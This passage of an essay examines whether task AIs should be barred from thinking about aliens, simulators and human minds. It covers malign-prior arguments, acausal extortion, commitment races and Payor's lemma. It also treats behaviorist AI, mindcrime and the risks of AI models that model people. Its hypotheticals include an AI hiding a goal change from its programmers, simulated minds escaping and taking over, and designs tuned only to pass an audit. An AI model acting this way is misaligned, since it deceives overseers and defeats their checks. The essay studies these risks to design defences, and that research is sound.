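So far, the AI has reached its conclusion by thinking about aliens. Christiano argued in 2016 that simulators could also influence a predictor that never sets out to think about them. His argument concerns the universal prior, which gives every computable explanation of the data a starting weight that falls with the length of its shortest program. If x is a string of observations, written as 0s and 1s, the universal prior gives it the weight

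M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next observation, one compares the weight of x followed by 1 with the weight of x followed by 0. For example, suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one of 100 bits that predicts a 1 and one of 103 bits that predicts a 0. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9.

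This method of prediction is called Solomonoff induction. Theorists use it as an ideal of reasoning from evidence, but nobody can carry it out exactly, because that would require knowing which programs never produce the next bit. It ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short program that simulates a universe gets more weight than a slightly longer one that answers immediately.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains how simulators could get into such a predictor. A program could predict what a person will type next by simulating the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and report what the person types in their simulation.

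The last program might be the shortest, even though it sounds absurdly roundabout. Xu compares it to a program in an imaginary version of Python where you have to type each letter of every command ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program in this version is to type that command with each letter repeated ten times and put normal Python inside the quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest way to describe a complicated universe might be to describe a simple one that contains simulators.

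The inhabitants of the simple universe would then control part of the prediction. Their best strategy would be to predict accurately for a long time, so that their program continues to fit the data, and then to give a false prediction when something important depends on it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which people ask the predictor what someone will write after a year of thinking in a sealed room, so that they don't have to wait. If the inhabitants had matched all the earlier data, they could substitute their own answer.

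Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then turns dishonest doesn't have to be longer than one that stays honest, because nobody has to write the dishonesty into it. The program contains only simple physics and a starting state, and its inhabitants evolve and think of the strategy themselves.

### How much weight the simulators would have

Xu estimated the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules. In the most compact language he found, the rules take about 4 bytes. He allowed 8 bytes for a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and 2 more for a rule that reads off the output. Allowing a generous margin, he put the total at 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thought that anyone using the universal prior for an important decision would already have at least a million bytes of information, and any program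 that fitted it would have to be about that long. The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody knows which starting patterns would produce intelligent life, but even a large error would be small compared with a million bytes.

The simulators could also specialize in the cases they care about. They only need to predict well in universes where someone uses a version of the universal prior that favors the simulators' own universe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes meet this condition. The simulators can also ignore unimportant decisions, which he thinks are perhaps 999 out of every 1,000. By neglecting everything else, they could raise their weight in those cases by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

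Dai compared the lengths more directly, using Wyeth's names for the two universes. Predictoria contains the people who are making the prediction, and Adversaria contains the simulators. For simplicity, Dai supposed that both have the same physical laws, P. If K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b, the shortest descriptions have these lengths:

- **The real planet:** K(P) + K(Predictoria's starting state | P) + K(the planet's location | the rest)
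- **One simulation of it:** K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting state | P) + K(the simulation's location | the rest)

The first terms are identical. Dai argued that the totals should also be nearly equal, because the program doesn't have to describe Adversaria's people and computers, which develop naturally from its starting state. Each simulation would then have about the same weight as the real planet. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, together they outweigh the planet by a trillion to one. Even if only one civilization in a million ever runs such simulations, the ratio is still a million to one.

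The comparison depends on civilizations like Adversaria being reasonably common. It also assumes that their simulations don't cancel each other out, since some civilizations might want the people of Predictoria to do one thing and others the opposite. Xu answers that weight falls so quickly with length that the simplest universe whose inhabitants care about a given decision would probably dominate. If several such universes were equally simple, their inhabitants could take turns, for instance by each acting with a probability of 1%.

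### Whether the simulators could use it

Critics doubt that the inhabitants of a program could work out how to control its output. The output depends on a rule about what to write and when, and the inhabitants can't see that rule or what it writes. A simple machine with 10 internal states that reads three tapes of 0s and 1s can be in 10 × 2³ = 80 different situations. In each of them it might write a 0, a 1 or nothing, so there are 3⁸⁰ possible rules, or about 10³⁸, and the world inside the machine looks the same under all of them. The inhabitants might build a huge beacon and never know whether it changed the output. If they believe that their world has matched somebody's data so far, they also have a reason not to interfere with it.

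Christiano replies that this difficulty isn't unique to the simulators. A program that predicts a camera on Earth by simulating physics also needs a complicated rule to find the camera. His argument therefore depends on whether the simulators can control some place that is easier to describe than an ordinary camera, such as the site of the most energetic event in their universe. They could try many such places at once. This seems right, but settling the dispute would then require comparing two very long descriptions that nobody can write down.

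Another objection is that nobody can compute the universal prior, so the simulators can only study people who use a practical substitute. Such a substitute would favor programs that give their answers quickly. A program that has to simulate a whole universe until life evolves, and then simulate a second universe, would be extremely slow, so it would have hardly any weight. The simulators might therefore have influence only over an ideal predictor that nobody uses.

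Defenders answer that one can manipulate a process without being able to reproduce it. For example, an expert on a government panel can often guess which signals will win the government's trust without building a copy of the government. But the expert has dealt with governments before, whereas the simulators would have to guess the habits of civilizations they know only from their own calculations. The objection about speed is the strongest one for a machine that has to answer in a reasonable time.

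A strict time limit would not remove the problem, as commenters on Wyeth's later essay found when they argued about a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. If some honest program within those limits is 100 bits long, the predictor's total excess error, over all the data it will ever see, is at most about 100 bits. But a prediction that gives the true outcome only a 0.1% chance adds about 10 bits of error, so this bound allows roughly ten such mistakes. A hostile program could make them on the decisions that matter most, which puts the builders back in Christiano's weak regime.

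### Wyeth's partial change of mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains why he came to think that the universal prior is mistaken. The argument did not impress him at first. He thought that if the prior correctly assigns a high probability to interference by simulators, then people should take that possibility seriously too, and it would not count as an attack.

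The mistake is that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume it is running on a computer. Under its prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so a hypothesis normally needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to something that thinks. The hypothesis that Adversaria's simulators produce the data avoids most of those extra bits, because the simulators care only about decision makers. Wyeth compares the result to the argument "I think, therefore God exists", in which someone is so surprised to be a thinking being that he infers a creator who takes a personal interest in him.

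In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the same blind spot in AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which uses Solomonoff induction to seek reward. They try to prove that AIXI, as a model of an agent that is part of its own world, really does fail in the ways people commonly say it does.

Wyeth still thinks the simulators face many obstacles. Adversaria must have simple physics and evolve intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time takes extra bits. Its inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care very much about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. The people of Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria.

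He also has an answer to Dai's point about restarting the copies. A program that predicts an intervention at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and few moments can have short descriptions. Only 1,023 strings of bits are shorter than 10 bits, for example, so at most 1,023 moments can have descriptions that short. As moments pass without an intervention, those with short descriptions become rare, and the predictor should eventually stop predicting interventions. But this could take many years, and it might continue to predict them around the most important decisions, which tend to be easy to describe.

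Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. He isn't sure whether the question matters for alignment. The debate has stayed open since. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of contributions last edited in February 2026, includes his essay, Xu's, and one by Charlie Steiner, who accepts in his title that the prior is malign but calls this "not a big deal".

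### What a ban on thinking about aliens would miss

Simulated copies could mislead an AI even if it doesn't use the universal prior. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) imagines an honest oracle that only predicts what people will observe. Humanity asks it whether the president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with a neighboring alien civilization or of giving in to its demands. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle decides that it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute, run by someone who wants to influence oracles like it, and that such simulators are more likely to share the aliens' values. It expects them to show the president approving if humanity gives in, so it predicts that.

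The oracle hasn't lied, and its answer looks like any other forecast. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability when the stakes differ so much between the simulation and the real world. Suppose the oracle assigns a 99.99% probability to being in a simulation, but a decision in the real world affects a billion times as much. Weighted by stakes, the real case outweighs the simulated one by about 100,000 to 1. Matolcsi doubts this will matter in practice in the near future, because truthful oracles are hard to build for more ordinary reasons.

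An epistemic exclusion could protect Matolcsi's oracle, which reaches its answer by explicitly thinking about who might be simulating it. If the oracle never considered that question, it would give the normal forecast. One commenter on Yudkowsky's article thought it "pretty futile" to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans can imagine, but the oracle's reasoning at least includes an explicit step that the exclusion could block.

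A predictor like the one in Christiano's argument runs a very large number of programs and adds up their predictions. The simulators are inside one of those programs, so there is no separate step of thinking about aliens to target. One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's essay observed that hostile agents in a prior don't feel like hostile agents to whoever has the prior, just like beliefs about how the world is.

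Suppose the strawberry AI works this way and considers whether changing the growth medium would please its users. The simulators' program, which has correctly predicted every earlier reaction, predicts that they will be delighted. A monitor that searched the AI's thoughts for aliens would find only a forecast about strawberries and users, both permitted subjects. The simulators' program is a proxy model, like the running score that stood in for the freezer, except that this proxy has aims of its own. To keep it out, the builders would have to restrict the kinds of program the AI may use to predict anything, including how strawberries grow.

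## Extortion by a superintelligence the AI only imagines

Simulated copies could mislead an AI about where it is. A distant superintelligence might also use acausal extortion to influence an AI that knows it is in a laboratory. It wouldn't have to send a threat, because the AI would work out for itself that the superintelligence punishes AIs that refuse some demand, and would give in. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, describes this as using a penalty to influence an agent that models you. In acausal trade, by contrast, two agents predict each other and both gain.

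### The imagined paperclip maximizer

Arbital's example is a paperclip maximizer, a common hypothetical in AI safety whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The task AI models one and concludes that the maximizer will do something very bad unless the task AI immediately changes its own goal to filling the universe with paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. If the task AI complies, it will still look to them like an obedient machine for growing strawberries.

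The example needs four premises:

1. The AI models the maximizer accurately enough to know what it demands and how it would respond to each answer.
2. The AI expects the maximizer to punish refusal and to hold back if the AI complies.
3. The AI believes that the punishment would be real, or at least would matter by the AI's own standards.
4. The AI gives in to threats of this kind.

To satisfy the first premise, the AI needs a reason to think that one demand outweighs the others. Knowing that paperclip maximizers are possible doesn't give it one, because it could just as easily imagine a mind that punishes AIs for making paperclips. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers several extortionists who threaten the same victim and try to outbid each other. The victim can't satisfy them all, and the essay tentatively suggests that this makes refusing everyone more attractive.

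The second premise fails if the maximizer would do the very bad thing anyway, since the AI would then gain nothing by complying.

The third depends on what the AI cares about. The maximizer can't reach the laboratory, so it would have to punish simulated copies of the AI or damage something far away that the AI values. An AI that only wants two strawberries on one particular plate offers few such targets compared with a sovereign AI that cares about everyone's welfare everywhere. Yudkowsky's fictional list of design principles includes not giving a hastily built machine a full description of human values, partly because a blackmailer could then threaten to cause whatever the machine ranks as worst. It also includes keeping the machine's utilities between 0 and 1, so that no outcome can seem vastly worse than an ordinary failure.

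An epistemic exclusion removes the first premise. The main alternative is to build an AI that understands such threats and refuses to give in to them, which removes the fourth.

### When a threat pays

Suppose that compliance is worth 20 to the maximizer and that carrying out a threat costs it 1. If the AI complies with probability p, the threat is worth on average

20p − 1(1 − p) = 21p − 1.

This is positive only if p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the AI had a 10% chance of complying, the maximizer would gain 1.1 on average by threatening it. If the chance were 2%, the maximizer would lose 0.58.

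The threshold is low because someone who makes a threat gives up nothing when it works. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted this with a successful promise, whose maker then has to deliver what was promised.

Bluffing would save the maximizer the 1, but, as with the simulated copies, a bluff wouldn't fool an AI that modeled the maximizer accurately.

The maximizer can still reduce its expected loss by threatening a chance of punishment instead of a certainty, as Schelling showed for threats in general. Suppose the AI would lose 5 by giving in and 100 if punished. A 10% chance of punishment means an average loss of 10, so giving in still looks better to the AI. The maximizer now loses only 0.1 on average when the threat fails, and the threshold falls to 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%. A harsher punishment would lower the threshold further.

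An AI that never models the maximizer has zero chance of complying because of its threat, so it stays below the threshold, however low that is. Threatening such an AI is therefore a net loss for the maximizer if carrying out the threat uses any resources.

### Whether ignorance protects

An AI could be safer for knowing less, and Schelling gave many examples of people who are protected by what they don't know or can't do. A witness in custody is harder to intimidate if nobody can tell him what to say. Someone facing extortion might drug himself or break the hand he signs checks with, so that he can't comply. A voter who can't prove how he voted can't sell his vote, and nobody gains by threatening him over it. Schelling stressed that ballot secrecy has to be mandatory, because if it were optional, a bully could order a voter to reveal his vote. Similarly, an AI would have weaker protection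 if it could lift its own exclusion.

These defences work best if the threatener knows about them. If he wrongly thinks his threat got through, he may carry it out, which hurts both sides. Schelling therefore thought that soldiers facing a riot should avoid eye contact and ignore the jeers, so the crowd can see that no messages are getting through.

A distant superintelligence can't observe the AI, so it would have to predict whether the AI is ignorant of its demand. If it can predict one AI well enough to design a threat for it, it can probably predict this too. But it might be considering a population of AIs that it can't tell apart. Suppose 90% of them never think about distant minds, and half of the rest would give in. Each threat then has a 5% chance of working, just above the 4.8% needed to make threats worthwhile. The superintelligence would therefore threaten them all and punish the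 95% that don't comply, most of which never knew about the demand. If 91% were ignorant, the chance would fall to 4.5% and the threats would no longer be worthwhile. Each AI's ignorance therefore protects it better if ignorance is common or easy to recognize.

The builders of a task AI mostly need a weaker guarantee, that the AI won't rewrite its goals to satisfy the maximizer's demand. An AI that has never thought of the demand won't do this, whatever the maximizer believes. A mistaken punishment would fall on something far away. That would be terrible if the victims were simulated beings who could suffer, but it wouldn't turn the AI against the people in the laboratory.

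The maximizer might also punish an ignorant AI to impress others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat can make later threats more credible, as it may for the mafia, but says such signals would probably hurt the threatener in most cases. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, which discusses Schelling's book, explains why a threatener might want an occasional refusal. Four kept promises give you some reason to trust a fifth, but a threat that works is never carried out, so four successful threats tell you nothing about whether the threatener would carry out the next one. If punishing one refusal brought the maximizer 1.5 in extra compliance elsewhere, its net gain would be 0.5, and the 4.8% threshold would disappear.

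But punishing an AI that never considered the demand would give nobody a reason to comply, because it would show only that the maximizer hurts AIs regardless of what they decide. Schelling gives the example of a policeman directing traffic, who has to ticket a driver who evidently saw his signal and ignored it. He has little reason to ticket a driver who evidently didn't see it, even if that driver took care not to look. The maximizer could instead threaten the builders for making an ignorant AI, but that threat would depend on humans' ability to model the maximizer, which is very poor.

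### Understanding threats and refusing them

An AI that refuses to give in to threats wouldn't need to avoid thinking about distant superintelligences. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues for this defence because even a superintelligence with a limited task will almost inevitably start thinking about others like it. The paper therefore recommends that builders get the AI's "logical immune system" right instead of trying to keep it from having such thoughts. The author admits to having no idea how to do this.

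The case for refusal comes from logical decision theory. A causal reasoner facing a credible threat compares a loss of 5 with a loss of 100 and gives in. A logical reasoner also considers how its policy affects whether anyone threatens it. Suppose the maximizer always threatens an AI it expects to give in and never threatens one it expects to refuse. An AI that gives in loses 5, while one that refuses loses nothing if the maximizer predicts it correctly and 100 if the prediction is wrong. Refusing is therefore better on average if the maximizer predicts correctly more than 95% of the time.

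Yudkowsky thinks a sane agent would follow a policy of this kind but wouldn't always have to refuse. His example is the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose you think $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. You accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average and the proposer would do better to offer an even split. In the paperclip example, the AI could give in up to 4.7% of the time and still leave the threatener with nothing to gain from threatening certain punishment. Threats that only risk punishment take fewer resources, so the AI would have to give in less often to deter them.

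This assumes that the threatener responds to the victim's policy, but the victim might equally respond to the threatener's. *Factors of extortion scenarios* imagines two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might give up because it sees that the victim will refuse, or the victim might give in because it sees that the threatener has committed itself to punishing refusal. The essay finds no obvious solution even in this case, and says it isn't clear which side gains from better prediction. It also mentions an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor has the advantage, because it can make a commitment that the better predictor sees and has to adapt to. A task AI with an exclusion would be the worse predictor.

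The theory also lacks a method of calculation. A logical reasoner has to ask what would happen if its own decision procedure gave a different answer, but a fixed procedure always gives the same answer to the same input. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under that impossible assumption. They list this as the main open question for functional decision theory, their version of the logical approach.

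In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents that judge actions purely by their consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to submit and submit to any credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once and crash.

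What matters here is the order in which agents learn about each other, so minds that never meet could still race to commit first. An AI could also commit itself more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early on to punish bullies heavily but have slightly different ideas of what a fair demand is. When they learn about each other, each sees the other as a bully and they go to war. He isn't certain that this will be a big problem. Yudkowsky thinks that only foolish agents would get trapped this way, but he has conceded that he has no good way to derive the right policy from first principles.

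*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposes that an agent avoid the trap by settling its policy on threats before it simulates anyone who might threaten it, and by making that policy moderate enough that a clash does little damage. For example, suppose two sides each demand 51% of a pie without looking at the other's demand. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, a small loss. Under the same rule, two demands of 60% would leave them with only 20% each.

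In effect, this proposal uses temporary ignorance to protect the AI until it has a policy of refusal. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might add the exception "I will yield to anyone who committed before realizing I would make this exception". This doesn't seem to encourage more threats, since it covers only agents whose commitments it couldn't have influenced. But if everyone adds it, committing early and blindly becomes advantageous again. The author also became less sure that an agent could settle its policy without accidentally imagining the other side too accurately.

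### A hostile model that escapes

An AI that refused every threat could still be in danger from its own model of a hostile superintelligence. If it predicts such a mind well enough, it is, to some degree, running one. Arbital warns that the simulated mind might "break out of the box" in many ways, and argues that the rule against having hostile superintelligences near us should also cover ones simulated inside an AI.

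Suppose the strawberry AI wants to know what the maximizer would say to an AI like itself. To predict the speech word for word, it has to generate words that a very capable mind chose to change the listener's behavior. The simulated mind might also find a bug in the software that runs it. The maximizer could influence the AI in either way without making a threat, so a policy of refusing threats wouldn't prevent this. Excluding distant superintelligences from the AI's reasoning would, if the exclusion also covered proxy models.

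A commenter on the Arbital page found the worry "really unconcerning" and thought it would matter only if speculating about aliens were a much better way to build a powerful AI than anything else people were doing. The commenter argued that by the time an AI had enough computing power for such speculation, it would also be thinking about how to think. Its builders would then need it to judge its own robustness correctly, which they have to achieve anyway. The commenter also feared that if safety researchers raise strange concerns on thin evidence, people will dismiss the well-founded ones too.

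The reply on the page describes a more specific case, in which a task AI has enormous computing power but its preferences lead it to use only a fraction of it. A hostile mind inside the AI would be smaller than the AI but wouldn't hold back in this way. That smaller mind might be enough to take over, which answers the objection that an AI can't contain a mind far larger than itself. The reply doesn't show how detailed the AI's model of the hostile mind would have to be, and an AI that only reasoned in general terms about what maximizers want would presumably be safe from this danger.

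### Whether norms would prevent extortion

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch thinks people worry too much about deals between one civilization and one distant mind. He argues that if one such mind matters, there are probably many, so a civilization would do better to find out what most of them value than to bargain with one. The minds could also agree on norms and refuse to trade with anyone who breaks them. He suggests that many of these norms concern respect for boundaries. For example, a civilization should get consent before it invades another's region with copies of itself or its ideas. Extortion seems to break such a norm.

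Critch also argues that distant minds don't need to simulate each other to reach an agreement, because short proofs are cheaper. Let x mean "both sides keep the agreement", and let □ mean "there is a proof that". Suppose the two sides are built so that □(□x → x) → x, which means that they keep the agreement if they can prove that a proof of x would guarantee x. A result called Payor's lemma then shows that they keep it:

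1. x → (□x → x), by ordinary logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because line 1 is provable.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and how the two sides are built.
4. □(□x → x), because line 3 is now provable.
5. x, from line 4 and how the two sides are built.

Neither the AI nor the superintelligence has to simulate the other simulating it. This helps cooperation but may also make extortion easier, since a short argument about a hostile mind might get an AI to give in as effectively as a detailed simulation. If so, an exclusion that blocked only simulations would be too narrow.

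A later LessWrong review of *Acausal normalcy* agreed that abstract reasoning matters more than simulation, but doubted that proofs are the right model. Searching for proofs is intractable, and nobody knows how to extend these results far beyond toy versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reviewer also said that Critch had little mathematics to support the role of boundaries. Norms may not restrain the strongest minds, since they have less to fear from others. A commenter on another forum made a similar point. But even a very powerful mind may be unsure how its power compares with that of others.

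Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms. His argument therefore gives builders little reason to rely on a task AI's judgement about distant minds. If the norms do restrain extortionists, they protect an AI that has never heard of the norms just as well.

### Why such threats fail against people

The best-known case of acausal extortion is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. New users of LessWrong regularly write about it in distress. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), Raemon, one of the forum's moderators, tells them that such threats don't work on humans. Raemon thinks that vaguely imagining a future AI isn't enough to make a specific deal with it, and that simulating one well enough would take at least a planet-sized brain.

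The essay quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2014 that the most blatant obstacle is that the future AI gains nothing by carrying out its threat, because punishing people can't change what they did. Logical decision theories weaken this objection, but the AI would still be tempted to bluff, since it would much prefer that people believe the threat without its using any resources to punish them. It has a reason to follow through only if people know it well enough to tell whether it is bluffing, and Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to get into that position, even on purpose.

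He conceded that two AIs that knew each other very well might overcome the same obstacle in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate with confidence. A capable AI might therefore be able to tell a real threat from a bluff, which would give an extortionist a reason to make real threats. The first commenter on Raemon's essay agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but for that reason was "pretty worried" about what would happen once advanced AI existed, whether or not it shared human values.

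People are safe from the basilisk because they are bad at modeling superintelligences. An epistemic exclusion is meant to keep a task AI equally bad at modeling them, even as it becomes far better than people at a task such as growing strawberries.

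## Human minds and the AI's own mind as excluded topics

A task AI could probably do without thinking about aliens, since they haven't affected anything it has to deal with. Avoiding thoughts about humans would be harder, because they have shaped almost everything around it. The strawberry AI takes its orders from people and works in a laboratory they laid out, with instruments they designed. Some researchers have nevertheless proposed that an AI should know very little about human minds, because an AI that understood its users well could manipulate them, and its models of people might even be people themselves.

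### The behaviorist AI

A behaviorist AI is allowed to use only approved models of minds, and would have only a crude model of its users. Arbital compares it to the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who worked when it was unfashionable for scientists to discuss what goes on inside people's heads.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* lists five aims for the restriction:

| Aim | What the builders would need |
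|---|---|
| No mindcrime when modeling humans | A test that every hypothesis about people has to pass |
| No mindcrime in the AI's internal processes | A similar test for its subprograms and for any changes to itself |
| No modeling of distant superintelligences | A way to notice such a model and stop it |
| No manipulation of programmers | A safe class of human models, and a way to tell whenever the AI is modeling a human |
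| Less access to self-improvement | Limits on how well the AI understands itself |

Preventing manipulation by excluding human minds would rule out more than it seems to, because Arbital counts a model of anything that humans partly affect as a model of humans. For the strawberry AI, that includes the delivery schedule for growth medium and the wording of its instructions. The AI might make an exception for its programmers and model their intentions in more detail, but not well enough to manipulate them. But an AI that can work out that "on a plate" rules out a plate in a sealed vault already knows something about what people will accept. It isn't clear how much useful knowledge of this kind the AI could have before it became dangerous.

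The fifth aim concerns the AI's own mind. An AI that understands how it works could redesign itself, and the improved version could do the same, until the builders had a far more capable machine than the one they tested. Arbital claims only that a behaviorist AI would find self-improvement "somewhat less accessible". This limited claim seems right, since an AI's program is software like any other, and an AI that is good at speeding up software might improve its own program without recognizing it as its own. A crude self-model might also keep the AI from concluding that it is a simulated copy.

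Arbital sketches two designs, one that detects forbidden models as they form and one that has little ability to form them. Either would leave most of the problem of building a safe task AI unsolved. Arbital still counts the behaviorist AI among the few known restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it useless, because a machine that understood only matter and technology could do a great deal.

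Christiano also expected people to reject the loss of usefulness. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its builders could almost control but that became dangerous once it started thinking about people. He thought such an AI would have something deeply wrong with it that would cause trouble one way or another.

### Mindcrime and the test it requires

Mindcrime, Bostrom's term for harm to conscious beings inside an AI, can happen without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky suggests in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that the most accurate model of a person may be a simulation detailed enough to be a person, just as astronomers could predict the planets very accurately only once they worked out where each one would be from moment to moment. The simulated person wouldn't have to be the person being modeled. A model that correctly predicts how Yudkowsky would answer "Are you conscious?" outputs "yes"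 for much the same reason he does.

An AI that models its users could create many people, because it considers many hypotheses and discards most of them. If it tried a thousand possible versions of each of ten users, it might create ten thousand people and delete nearly all of them when they failed to match the users' behavior.

Arbital accepts that a capable AI might be efficient enough to avoid this, reasoning about a whole range of possible people at once without simulating any particular one. But a model of a mind can leave some parts abstract and still compute the rest in enough detail to be conscious, and nobody knows how much detail that takes.

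An AI could also simulate the inhabitants of other worlds, or contain a conscious subprogram for a routine task such as allocating memory. When it considers how to improve itself, it may model possible future versions, some of which might be conscious even if the AI is not. Builders who thought it acceptable to create one conscious AI might end up creating and erasing trillions. Yudkowsky's fictional list, which *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces, begins by requiring that the machine itself have no conscious experience, for moral rather than safety reasons.

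To screen out conscious models, the AI would need what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, a test that examines a computation and returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test may return "don't know" for any number of computations that aren't people, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for one that is. The builders therefore don't need to know exactly what consciousness is, as long as they can be sure that some computations lack it.

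A test that clears nothing would satisfy this definition, as would one that clears only rocks, an example in LessWrong's entry *nonperson predicate*. A useful test also has to clear enough complicated programs, including adequate models of human behavior, to build a capable AI from them. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that he had no such test.

Builders can't clear a whole family of programs in advance if some of its members can act as general-purpose computers. Even a model of gravity could carry out the same computation as a person if it simulated an enormous and carefully arranged system of stars and planets. An AI under pressure to predict people would tend to find such loopholes, because if it can't use a conscious model of a person, the next best predictor is probably very similar.

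The test is also a program, and one commenter on Arbital noted that a sufficiently complicated test might create a person while analyzing a program that wouldn't have. The builders also can't safely ask the AI to work out what consciousness is, since it might simulate conscious people to find the answer. Another commenter objected that Arbital switches between "sentient", which covers at least all mammals, and "sapient", which just means intelligent and would cover any capable AI. The builders would have to decide which beings matter before they could write the test.

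A behaviorist AI would avoid part of this difficulty by using only models of people that are too simple to be conscious. A table of when requests arrive, for example, is surely not a person. But the AI would still have many other programs, and one of them might contain a mind even if it was meant to be about something else.

### The case against human models

Someone who dismisses mindcrime and alien extortion might still worry about an AI that knows its users too well. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) start with the problem of checking such an AI's work. Their "human models" include any model of what people want or approve of, and they call for more practical research on AI that doesn't use them.

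Suppose a city wants an AI to design its mass transit system. Officials first test the AI on data for an imaginary city, then on stranger data to see whether it still works. Its designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. If the AI knows only about transit, a design that looks good probably is good. But if the AI also knows what officials approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good, which may be easier to produce than a good one.

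For example, suppose that half of the AI's designs are good and that the officials pass 95% of the good ones. If the AI doesn't model the officials, they also pass 10% of the bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%. If the AI models their taste so well that they pass 80% of its bad designs, the probability falls to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.4), or about 54%. It was 50% before the audit, so the officials have learned almost nothing.

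Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. They admit that removing human models wouldn't completely solve the problem. If the officials keep adjusting the AI until they can find no flaws in its designs, they may end up with an AI whose flaws they can't see. But the officials make a limited number of adjustments, whereas an AI with a human model can look for convincing designs every time it thinks.

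One critic agreed that human models make audits less independent, but thought this mattered far less than designing the AI well. The critic added that an AI whose designs satisfy people must have some information about what people like.

Bugs could also do more damage in an AI that understands people. If a mistake reversed the goal of an AI that solves puzzles, the AI might be useless or even dangerous, but it would have no particular interest in people. The same mistake in an AI that represents what people want could make it pursue the opposite. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, but the model still wrote natural English. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep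 and noticed only when training had finished.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could turn an AI that models people into one that manipulates them, since the two are "very close" in design. One commenter said this sounded like magical thinking, and compared it to canceling a simple police program that predicts which crimes detectives will solve because it is too close to a program that commits perfect crimes. Garrabrant later explained that he was less concerned about an AI suddenly switching from modeling to manipulation than about whether an observer could tell the difference.

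Human models could also make an AI easier to threaten, which is one reason Yudkowsky's fictional list keeps a full description of human values out of the AI. The critic of the audit argument replied that such threats can hurt us only if the AI shares our values, and that an aligned AI open to threats is better than an unaligned one. This reply is reasonable if alignment is the alternative, but it is less reassuring for an AI meant only to grow strawberries, since its builders could have left most human values out.

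Kumar and Garrabrant also list mindcrime, because a model of a human is more likely than most models to share whatever makes humans matter morally. They mention unexpected agents too, since an AI that has to predict someone who plans ahead might search through many possible predictors, some of which could be planners with their own goals. But Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make this only slightly more likely.

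### Traces of people in the task

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human models would be hard to avoid. An AI could hardly design a transit system without knowing when people travel and how far they will walk. Even a task that seems to have nothing to do with people, such as an abstract puzzle, contains some information about whoever designed it, especially if they meant it to represent a human problem. An AI may therefore acquire an implicit human model even if its builders never give it an explicit one.

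It is also hard to see how an AI could do what its builders mean without modeling them. Some tasks may be easiest to do the way humans do them, and an AI that copied the human method would also learn about people.

One commenter argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of things the AI might do, so picking the right one of 1,024 bus networks takes ten bits. An AI with enough bits to choose well across many tasks must know a lot about people, whether or not anyone calls that knowledge a human model.

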